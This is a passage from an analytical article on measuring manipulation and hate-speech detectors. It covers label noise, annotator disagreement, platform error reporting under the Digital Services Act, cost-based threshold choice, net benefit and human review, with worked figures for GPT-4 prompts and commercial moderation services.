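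*CogManip* (2026) assesses its own model judge more favorably. Its human annotators used the scale very differently, with some giving scores from 0 to 120, while most of the judge's scores were between 20 and 40. After the researchers rescaled each annotator's scores to the same average and spread, the correlation with the judge was 0.459, which they consider strong evidence of consistency. That seems generous, since the two sets of scores share only about a fifth of their variance. Rescaling also removes differences in how readily people see manipulation, which determine the label when the answer must be yes or no.

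### What wrong labels do to the measures

Suppose a detector is perfect, but 10% of the reference labels are flipped at random. In the table, "apparent" means measured against the flipped labels.

| | 10,000 texts, 69% manipulative | 10,000 texts, 1% manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent true positives | 6,210 | 90 |
| Apparent false positives | 690 | 10 |
| Apparent false negatives | 310 | 990 |
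| Apparent true negatives | 2,790 | 8,910 |
| Apparent precision | 90% | 90% |
| Apparent recall | 95% | 8.3% |
| Apparent false positive rate | 20% | 0.11% |

Accuracy is 90% in both columns, but the other measures are distorted in different ways. When most texts are manipulative, as in MentalManip, those mislabelled as innocent add substantially to the small innocent class, so a detector that never flags an innocent text appears to flag a fifth of them. At 1% prevalence, 990 innocent texts are wrongly labelled manipulative, while only 90 manipulative texts are labelled correctly. The detector correctly does not flag those 990, so it appears to miss almost all the manipulative texts.

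*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) found the same pattern in simulations that tested a perfect medical classifier against imperfect labels. When 10% of patients had the disease, small errors in the labels for healthy patients greatly lowered apparent recall, while apparent specificity stayed above 98%. When 90% had it, label errors distorted specificity more easily.

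Real labelling errors are concentrated in borderline texts, so annotators would not mislabel 10% of ordinary messages. But even if they mislabelled only 1% of innocent texts and 10% of manipulative ones, a perfect detector would have a measured recall of just 48% at 1% prevalence. Low measured recall in rare-event screening may therefore be due more to labelling errors than to the detector's mistakes.

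Wrong labels can also make a detector look better than it is. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (2023) distinguishes label errors that are independent of the classifier's errors from those that are correlated with them. If annotators and a detector both label angry but non-manipulative text as manipulative, the detector's false positives are counted as correct flags. This risk is higher when the same annotators labelled both the detector's fine-tuning data and its test set.

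If the error rates of the labels are known, it's possible to correct for them. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derived formulas for medical tests. The one for the true number of positives, adapted to manipulation, is:

- manipulative texts = (all texts × label specificity − texts labelled innocent) / (label recall + label specificity − 1)

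In the 1% example, 8,920 texts are labelled innocent, and the labels have a recall and specificity of 0.9. The formula correctly gives (9,000 − 8,920) / 0.8 = 100 manipulative texts, but with an estimated specificity of 0.89 it would give −25. Measuring those error rates also requires a better set of labels, which may not exist for disputed texts.

### Ways to label disputed texts

The simplest remedy is to collect several labels for each text and use the majority. If three annotators each made independent errors on 10% of texts, the majority label would be wrong on 2.8%. At 1% prevalence, a perfect detector's apparent recall would rise from 8% with one annotator to 26% with three and 54% with five. The gain is smaller if annotators tend to misjudge the same texts.

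Researchers can also keep the annotators' votes as a soft label. A dialogue that one of three annotators called manipulative gets a label of 0.33, and a flag on it counts as one third of a true positive and two thirds of a false positive. By this scoring, no detector could have an error rate below 9% on MentalManip's 4,000 dialogues, because any verdict on a disputed dialogue adds at least a third of an error. This minimum gives readers a realistic target, although three votes are a crude estimate of what people in general would say.

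Another option is to let annotators answer "unclear". In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) explain why a forced choice can mislead. A person and a model may both consider "yes" and "no" reasonable for the same text. If the person tends to settle such cases with "no" and the model with "yes", they will seem to disagree. Guerdan and colleagues propose adding a "maybe" option or asking raters to select every answer they find reasonable. When they tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the judge selected by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by their approach.

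An "unclear" option won't capture all disagreement. In IMPACTeen, annotators had modest agreement on whether influence was present, yet they chose "hard to assess" for that question in only 69 of 5,100 records, evidently because most of them thought they could tell. A study that uses an unclear class should still report how many of those texts the detector flags, since dropping them would again limit the test to texts that annotators agree on.

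Experts can also adjudicate by reviewing doubtful cases and giving each a final label. In IMPACTeen, a psychologist did this for the 84 texts in which no influence technique had at least three of five votes. Reviewing only the detector's apparent errors saves money on a large test set, but every changed label then favours the detector, and texts on which the detector and the label are both wrong are never reviewed. Tittelfitz (2023), in *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise*, studied a more extreme version at Amazon, where the model's own scores decide which labels to clean. He found that this leads to underestimates of the false positive rate even if few labels end up wrong. A fairer review would include a random sample of the apparently correct verdicts and hide the detector's answer from the reviewer.

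The main objection to adjudication is that expert review can't remove disagreement that reflects people's values. In the earlier example, Nina reminds her brother that she gave up a summer to look after him. Even if two people agree on every fact, one may consider this a fair reason because they think siblings owe each other such favours, while the other may label it guilt-tripping because they don't.

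In one IMPACTeen example, a mother tells her son Kuba that nobody will take him seriously in ripped jeans. The teenage annotator thought she was using fear and rated the possible consequences as significant. The communication expert rated them as moderate and noted that Kuba also used an influence technique when he said that everyone wears such jeans.

Repeated labelling can help distinguish differences in values from carelessness. Szczęsny and colleagues had each annotator label 30 texts at the start and again at the end. Annotators who contradict their own earlier labels may have been inattentive or changed their minds, but a disagreement between two annotators that persists in both rounds is more likely to be a real difference in judgement.

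A platform can settle disputed cases for its own purposes with a written rule, for example that people may remind each other of past favours as long as the reminder is true. It can then measure its detector's errors against that rule. But a user who rejects the rule will still regard some flags that are correct under it as false accusations, so the platform should also measure the false positive rate against labels from the people whose messages it screens.

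## The cost of flagging innocent speech and where to set the threshold

Anyone who runs a manipulation detector accepts some number of false flags for each manipulative message it catches. A default threshold or a plain yes/no prompt sets that number even if nobody chose it. The right number depends on who each kind of error harms and what happens after a message is flagged.

A miss leaves a target unprotected. Someone may send their savings to a romance scammer, or spend another year with a partner who controls them through guilt. But a miss adds only the harm that a flag would have prevented. If one person in five acts on a warning, about four fifths of the harm would have happened anyway.

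The cost of a false flag depends on its consequences:

- A private warning interrupts the user and may make them suspect a partner or relative who did nothing wrong. Frequent false warnings also teach people to ignore the correct ones.
- Human review takes up a moderator's time and lets a stranger read a private conversation.
- Removal silences the writer and deprives readers of the text.
- A report to the police or a child protection agency can expose an innocent person to an investigation, which a later correction may not undo.

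Both errors can drive people away from a platform. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which wrongly removing disability-related content led people to censor themselves and disengage. It also cites evidence that people feel less safe on a platform, and trust it less, when it leaves hate speech up.

### Whom detectors flag by mistake

In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services that score text for hate speech by sending them about five million queries. The services have probably changed since then. The table shows results for Civil Comments, a set of reader comments from news sites, and ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set of hate speech that mostly avoids slurs.

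| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged / hateful missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged / hateful missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% / 28.1% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% / 25.6% | 5.6% / about 54% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw, part of Google) | 3.3% / 20.9% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

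(The paper prints 33.2% for OpenAI's misses on ToxiGen, but that doesn't fit the reported accuracy of 70.3% on a balanced set, which implies about 54%.)

False positives were more common for texts about some groups than for texts about others. ToxiGen has 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. In another experiment, the researchers changed only the group named in a sentence, replacing a majority group with a minority. Using the word "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average, enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.3 to above a threshold of 0.5.

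Two of the researchers also read a sample of the false positives. Many were neutral or descriptive sentences that mentioned a group. Others were counter-speech, which answers hate speech and often repeats its words, or contained slurs that members of a group had reclaimed for themselves. The services therefore wrongly flagged speech by some of the people hate speech detection is supposed to protect. Depending on the service, the researchers judged 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives to be hateful after all, so some of the apparent errors were due to wrong labels.

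No comparable audit seems to exist for manipulation detectors. Profanity and signs of conflict, which earlier tests linked to false positives, may be their equivalent of the identity terms. If so, the detectors would most often wrongly flag people who argue bluntly, and perhaps victims who angrily confront a manipulator.

Tuzhykov's audit of Tuteliq Detect, the commercial service discussed earlier, found the opposite tendency. On English text about scams, social engineering, gambling and bullying, the service flagged 1.3% of harmless cases and caught 88.6% of harmful ones. (The vendor had engaged the company that paid for the audit, but had no editorial control over it.)

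Recall was only 58.8% for love bombing, in which someone showers a target with affection to gain influence over them. That figure fits 20 of 34 cases, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 42% to 74%. The service also caught only 70.4% of attempts to move a conversation to another platform. These tactics often come before any request for money, when a warning could do the most good. Among the speaker roles, recall was lowest for bystanders reporting ongoing harm, at 63.6%, although Tuzhykov sent their reports without the special settings the service offers for them.

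### What platforms disclose about their errors

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break the indicators down by language. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) found that the law didn't specify which measure of accuracy to use or which texts to measure it on. They warned that platforms could choose whatever made them look best.

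To illustrate the problem, they built a crude filter that removes comments containing any of ten keywords, and ran it on 1.7 million comments, of which about 100,000 were toxic. It removed 57,000 comments, about 33,000 of them toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, but it found only a third of the toxic comments. Removing nothing would have been 94.1% accurate.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a standard template for providers to report the accuracy, precision and recall of each classifier. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) notes that providers must also describe how they calculated these indicators. The first reports in the new format were due in February 2026.

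The template doesn't include the false positive rate, but readers can calculate it from precision, recall and accuracy if all three come from the same representative sample. For the keyword filter, it is about 1.5%. However, the template's wording limits these scores to "automatically removed content". Taken literally, this makes recall and accuracy useless, because a set of removed posts contains no misses. Recall would always be 100%, and accuracy would be the same as precision.

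TikTok's figures show how little a single accuracy score reveals. For the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy rate of 99.2% and about 27.8 million removals. For the second half, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports about 112 million removals, 93.8% of them automated, with 97.6% of the automated decisions later confirmed as accurate. If the other 2.4% were mistakes, TikTok's automated systems wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in those six months. If the 99.2% rate applied to all removals in the first half, about 220,000 were mistakes.

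The later total included comments for the first time, and the two accuracy rates may measure different things, so these figures don't show that TikTok's moderation got worse. The 97.6% is a precision, and TikTok could have reached it whether it found nearly all of the violating content or very little of it. Nor does it show how likely an innocent post was to be removed, because that also depends on how many innocent posts there were.

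Platforms must also report how many moderation decisions they reversed after complaints. These reversals reveal some false positives, but not the ones nobody complained about. A high reversal rate could mean either a bad detector or a fair appeals process.

Measuring recall takes many labels. In the keyword example, 4.1% of the comments that the filter left up were toxic. Estimating that share to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,250 labels from a simple random sample. If the share were 0.5%, the same precision would take about 19,000.

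Wei and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by using a second classifier to group the remaining texts by score. People label a random sample from each group, with more labels where the share of toxic text is most uncertain, and the researchers weight each group's results by its size. A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias it, because people supply the labels. In the researchers' simulations, the best version needed up to half as many labels as simple random sampling.

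They recommend that regulators look at precision and recall and not rely on accuracy or F1 alone.

### The threshold that minimises expected cost

If we can put a cost on each error, the best threshold follows from a short calculation by Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Let q be the probability that a text is manipulative, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. If correct verdicts cost nothing:

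- expected cost of flagging = (1 − q) × C_FP
- expected cost of not flagging = q × C_FN

Flagging is cheaper when q × C_FN is greater than (1 − q) × C_FP, which means that:

- threshold = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how harmful one error is relative to the other, so the harms don't have to be measured in money. If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is more harmful than a false alarm, the threshold is lower, and it can be right to act on a suspicion that is probably wrong. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives a medical example in which missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure, so doctors should operate when the risk is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

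The same detector needs different thresholds for different uses. The cost ratios in this table are invented.

| What a flag triggers | Cost of a miss, in false flags | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | 50 | 2% |
| Human review | 20 | 5% |
| Removal | 1 | 50% |
| Report to the authorities | 1/20 | 95% |

Correct verdicts can also have costs, so Elkan's full formula uses the difference between the cost of a wrong verdict and the cost of a right one. For a manipulative text, this is the harm of a miss minus the harm that still happens after a correct flag. Using the full harm of a miss instead would make the threshold too low. Elkan prefers to measure benefits from a fixed baseline, because people who list costs often use different baselines without noticing.

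The relative cost of the two kinds of error can also vary from one message to another. Elkan gives the example of credit card fraud, where the cost of approving a fraudulent payment depends on its size. Similarly, a screening service could use a lower threshold for a message that asks for £5,000 than for one that asks for help with a household chore.

The formula requires calibrated probabilities, and a score that is calibrated on a test set is no longer calibrated where manipulation is rarer. Elkan derives a correction, which is simplest in odds:

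- new odds = old odds × (odds of manipulation in the new setting / odds in the test set)

Ma and colleagues' test set has 2.24 manipulative texts for every innocent one. If only 1% of texts were manipulative, the ratio would be 1 to 99, and the odds of manipulation implied by each score would be about 222 times lower. A score of 0.90 would then mean a 3.9% probability of manipulation, and a platform that wanted to flag texts more likely to be manipulative than not would need a threshold of 0.9955. This correction assumes that the mix of texts within each class stays the same, which is doubtful for innocent text.

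Many detectors give extreme probabilities after reasoning in writing. If such a detector still ranks texts well, the best threshold can be found by experiment, as Elkan advises for a similar problem. In Tuteliq Detect's results on gambling harm, every harmful English case had a higher risk score than every harmless one, but the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful cases. A lower threshold would have caught all of them without any false flags on that test set.

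### The price of 57 more catches

Intent-aware prompting, in which GPT-4 summarises each speaker's intent before it gives a verdict, caught 57 more manipulative dialogues than the zero-shot prompt and wrongly flagged 14 more innocent ones. On the test set, the change is therefore worthwhile if a miss costs more than about a quarter of a false flag. At other prevalences (p), with the same error rates, the exchange rate is:

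- false flags per extra catch = (rise in FPR / rise in recall) × (1 − p) / p

| Prevalence | Extra catches per 10,000 | Extra false flags per 10,000 | False flags per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% (test set) | 651 | 160 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 94 | 467 | 5 |
| 1% | 9.4 | 513 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 518 | 550 |

At 1% prevalence, the new prompt is worth using only if a miss is at least 54 times as bad as a false flag. This estimate has a large sampling error. The false positive rate could have risen by as much as 13 points, which would raise the ratio to about 140. The rate could also have fallen, in which case the new prompt would catch more harmful text without adding false flags.

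A platform should also consider not using GPT-4 for this. With the zero-shot prompt, it makes about 51 false flags for every correct one at 1% prevalence. The platform can compare both prompts with flagging nothing and flagging everything to find which option does the least harm, given how it weighs false flags against misses.

| Cost of a miss, in false flags | Cheapest option at 1% prevalence |
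|---|---|
| Below 51 | Flag nothing |
| 51 to 54 | Zero-shot prompt |
| 54 to 273 | Intent-aware prompt |
| Above 273 | Flag everything |

The zero-shot prompt is the best choice only in a very narrow range, so almost anyone who thinks misses are bad enough to justify screening with GPT-4 should also accept the extra false flags from the intent-aware prompt.

A better detector changes the decision much more than a better prompt does. At the same prevalence, Tuteliq Detect's error rates on English text would produce about 1.5 false flags per catch, so it would be worth using if a miss were more than about 1.5 times as bad as a false flag, a far lower ratio than the other detector requires. But its test covered different harms and used synthetic messages, so the two detectors aren't directly comparable.

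### F-beta and net benefit

Researchers who want to give misses more weight often use F-beta, an adjustable version of F1:

- F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

With β = 1, the Fβ score is F1. With β = 2, it is F2, and each false negative counts as much as four false positives in the denominator. F2 would be a natural choice if you thought a false negative was four times as bad as a false positive.

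But F-beta doesn't keep that ratio fixed. By the same argument as for F1, flagging one more text raises F-beta if the text's probability of being manipulative is above F-beta / (1 + β²). Setting this equal to Elkan's threshold gives the cost ratio that F-beta implies:

- cost of a miss, in false flags = (1 + β²) / F-beta − 1

The lower a detector's F2 score, the more false flags it takes to equal one miss. A miss counts as much as four false flags when F2 is a perfect 1, and as much as nine when F2 is 0.5. At 1% prevalence, GPT-4's F2 is 0.0866 with the zero-shot prompt and 0.0870 with the intent-aware prompt, so a miss counts about as much as 56 false flags. The intent-aware prompt therefore scores slightly higher, even though it adds 54 false flags for each extra catch.

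Like F1, F-beta ignores true negatives. On Ma and colleagues' test set, flagging everything gives an F2 of 0.918, well above the 0.790 for the intent-aware prompt.

Net benefit keeps the ratio fixed. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which uses this measure, in 2006 to evaluate medical tests and prediction models. The user first chooses a threshold probability t, the lowest probability at which acting would be worthwhile. Then, for n texts:

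- net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

The factor t / (1 − t) is the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is as harmful as 100 false positives, t is 1/101 and the factor is 0.01. The table shows net benefit per 10,000 texts at 1% prevalence. Each figure is the number of correct flags that would give the same net benefit if there were no false positives.

| Cost of a miss, in false flags | Flag nothing | Zero-shot | Intent-aware | Flag everything |
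|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | −107 | −123 | −395 |
| 100 | 0 | 34 | 38 | 1 |
| 500 | 0 | 62 | 70 | 80 |

The method compares the detector with flagging nothing and flagging everything. If a miss is treated as 20 times as bad as a false flag, both prompts do worse than flagging nothing. At 500 times, the detector does worse than flagging everything, because the harm from its misses outweighs the benefit of leaving innocent conversations alone.

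*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* identifies the main difficulty: the benefit of a correct decision and the harm of a false positive are usually unknown and impossible to measure. Analysts usually respond by plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds, so that readers can choose one that fits their own values. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which applies this method to screening for opioid misuse, uses thresholds from 5% to 50%. A 5% threshold means that a miss is considered 19 times as bad as a false positive, and a 50% threshold means that the two are considered equally bad. At 1% prevalence, neither GPT-4 prompt would have a positive net benefit at any threshold in that range.

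A net benefit calculation can let the rescue of one target outweigh the harm to 100 wrongly accused people, even though the accused gain nothing from the rescue. Plotting net benefit over a range of values doesn't settle whether this is fair. A platform might reasonably cap the false positive rate for serious consequences, such as a report to the police, and minimise total harm only within that limit.

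### Is early protection worth the false flags?

Ma and colleagues, who prioritise early detection, concede that the added false positives might introduce "therapeutic costs". But for a private warning, a ratio of 54 isn't absurd. If each false warning wastes ten seconds, 54 of them waste nine minutes, which is little compared with preventing one fraud or helping one person recognise that they are being controlled.

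The exchange rate also depends on prevalence. People usually paste a conversation into a support tool because something worries them. If 10% of those conversations were manipulative, the exchange rate would be five to one. These users would also have asked for the assessment.

The strongest reply is that the harm from a false warning doesn't stay small when nearly all warnings are false. At 1% prevalence, the intent-aware prompt would flag about 4,110 of 10,000 conversations, and 98% of those flags would be false. Users would soon learn to dismiss the warnings, which would then prevent nothing. A user who believed a false one might lose trust in an honest partner, which is far worse than losing ten seconds.

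Repeated screening further weakens the case for the intent-aware prompt. Suppose the service screens five conversations between the same two people and its errors are independent. The zero-shot prompt would miss only 0.3% of persistent manipulators all five times, so the intent-aware prompt could hardly improve on it. But the intent-aware prompt would flag 93% of innocent pairs at least once. Real errors aren't independent, since a subtle manipulator may escape every time and a couple who swear a lot may be flagged every time. Still, an early miss matters less when manipulation recurs than in a fraud that needs only one successful message.

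The argument for early protection is therefore strongest for optional tools used by people who already suspect something. It is weak for automatic warnings on everyday conversations, and it does not justify removals or reports to the authorities at these error rates.

### Adding a human reviewer

If a person reads every flagged conversation before anyone acts on it, a false flag no longer leads directly to an accusation. At 1% prevalence, the result depends on how well the reviewer tells correct flags from false ones. The table shows what happens to the extra flags from the intent-aware prompt.

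| Reviewer | Extra manipulative conversations acted on | Extra innocent conversations acted on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one who approves every flag | 9.4 | 513 | 54 |
| Upholds 86% of correct flags and 27% of false ones | 8.1 | 139 | 17 |
| Upholds 90% of correct flags and 5% of false ones | 8.5 | 26 | 3 |

The middle row uses the rates at which one MentalManip annotator's votes matched another's, and the last row uses invented rates for a more careful reviewer. Both rows assume that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. But a conversation that misleads the detector may also mislead the reviewer. Hartmann and colleagues also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too much.

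Even with the careful reviewer, most of the actions would be mistaken, because the reviewer would uphold about 71 correct flags and 202 false ones from the intent-aware prompt. The new prompt also sends the reviewer 523 more conversations. At three minutes each, these take about 26 hours to review, or three hours per extra manipulative conversation acted on. In total, strangers would read 41% of innocent conversations.

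A reviewer can still justify a much lower threshold. Suppose a wrongful action costs 1 unit, a miss costs 10 and reading a conversation costs 0.02. Without review, Elkan's formula gives a threshold of 1/11, or 9%. With the careful reviewer, sending a conversation for review is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the cost of reading plus the risk of a wrongful action:

- q × 0.9 × 10 > 0.02 + (1 − q) × 0.05 × 1

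This holds when q is above about 0.8%. If the loss of privacy raises the harm of reading a conversation to 0.2 units, the threshold rises to 2.8%, above the 1.9% of GPT-4's flags that would be correct.

### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation of a manipulation detector should let readers apply their own prevalence and cost ratio. That requires:

- the four error counts, with confidence intervals for recall and the false positive rate
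- recall at one or more stated false positive rates, such as 1%
- precision at the prevalence expected in use
- false positive rates for different kinds of innocent text, such as quarrels, warnings, victims' accounts and everyday messages
- the assumed cost of a miss relative to a false flag, and what a flag triggers

For Ma and colleagues' intent-aware prompt, the published results allow only part of this.

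| Item | Intent-aware prompt |
|---|---|
| Error counts | 475 TP, 130 FN, 110 FP, 160 TN |
| Recall | 78.5% (95% interval 75.1% to 81.6%) |
| False positive rate | 40.7% (95% interval 35.0% to 46.7%) |
| Recall at 1% FPR | Unknown, because the prompt returns only yes or no |
| Precision at 1% prevalence | 1.9%, if the error rates stay the same |
| False positive rate by type of innocent text | Not reported |
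| Cost ratio needed to prefer it to zero-shot at 1% prevalence | About 54 |

Evaluators should also name the exact model version and run the test more than once. When Tuzhykov sent the same 2,332 cases to the same release of Tuteliq Detect three times, 74 (3.2%) got a different decision in at least one run.
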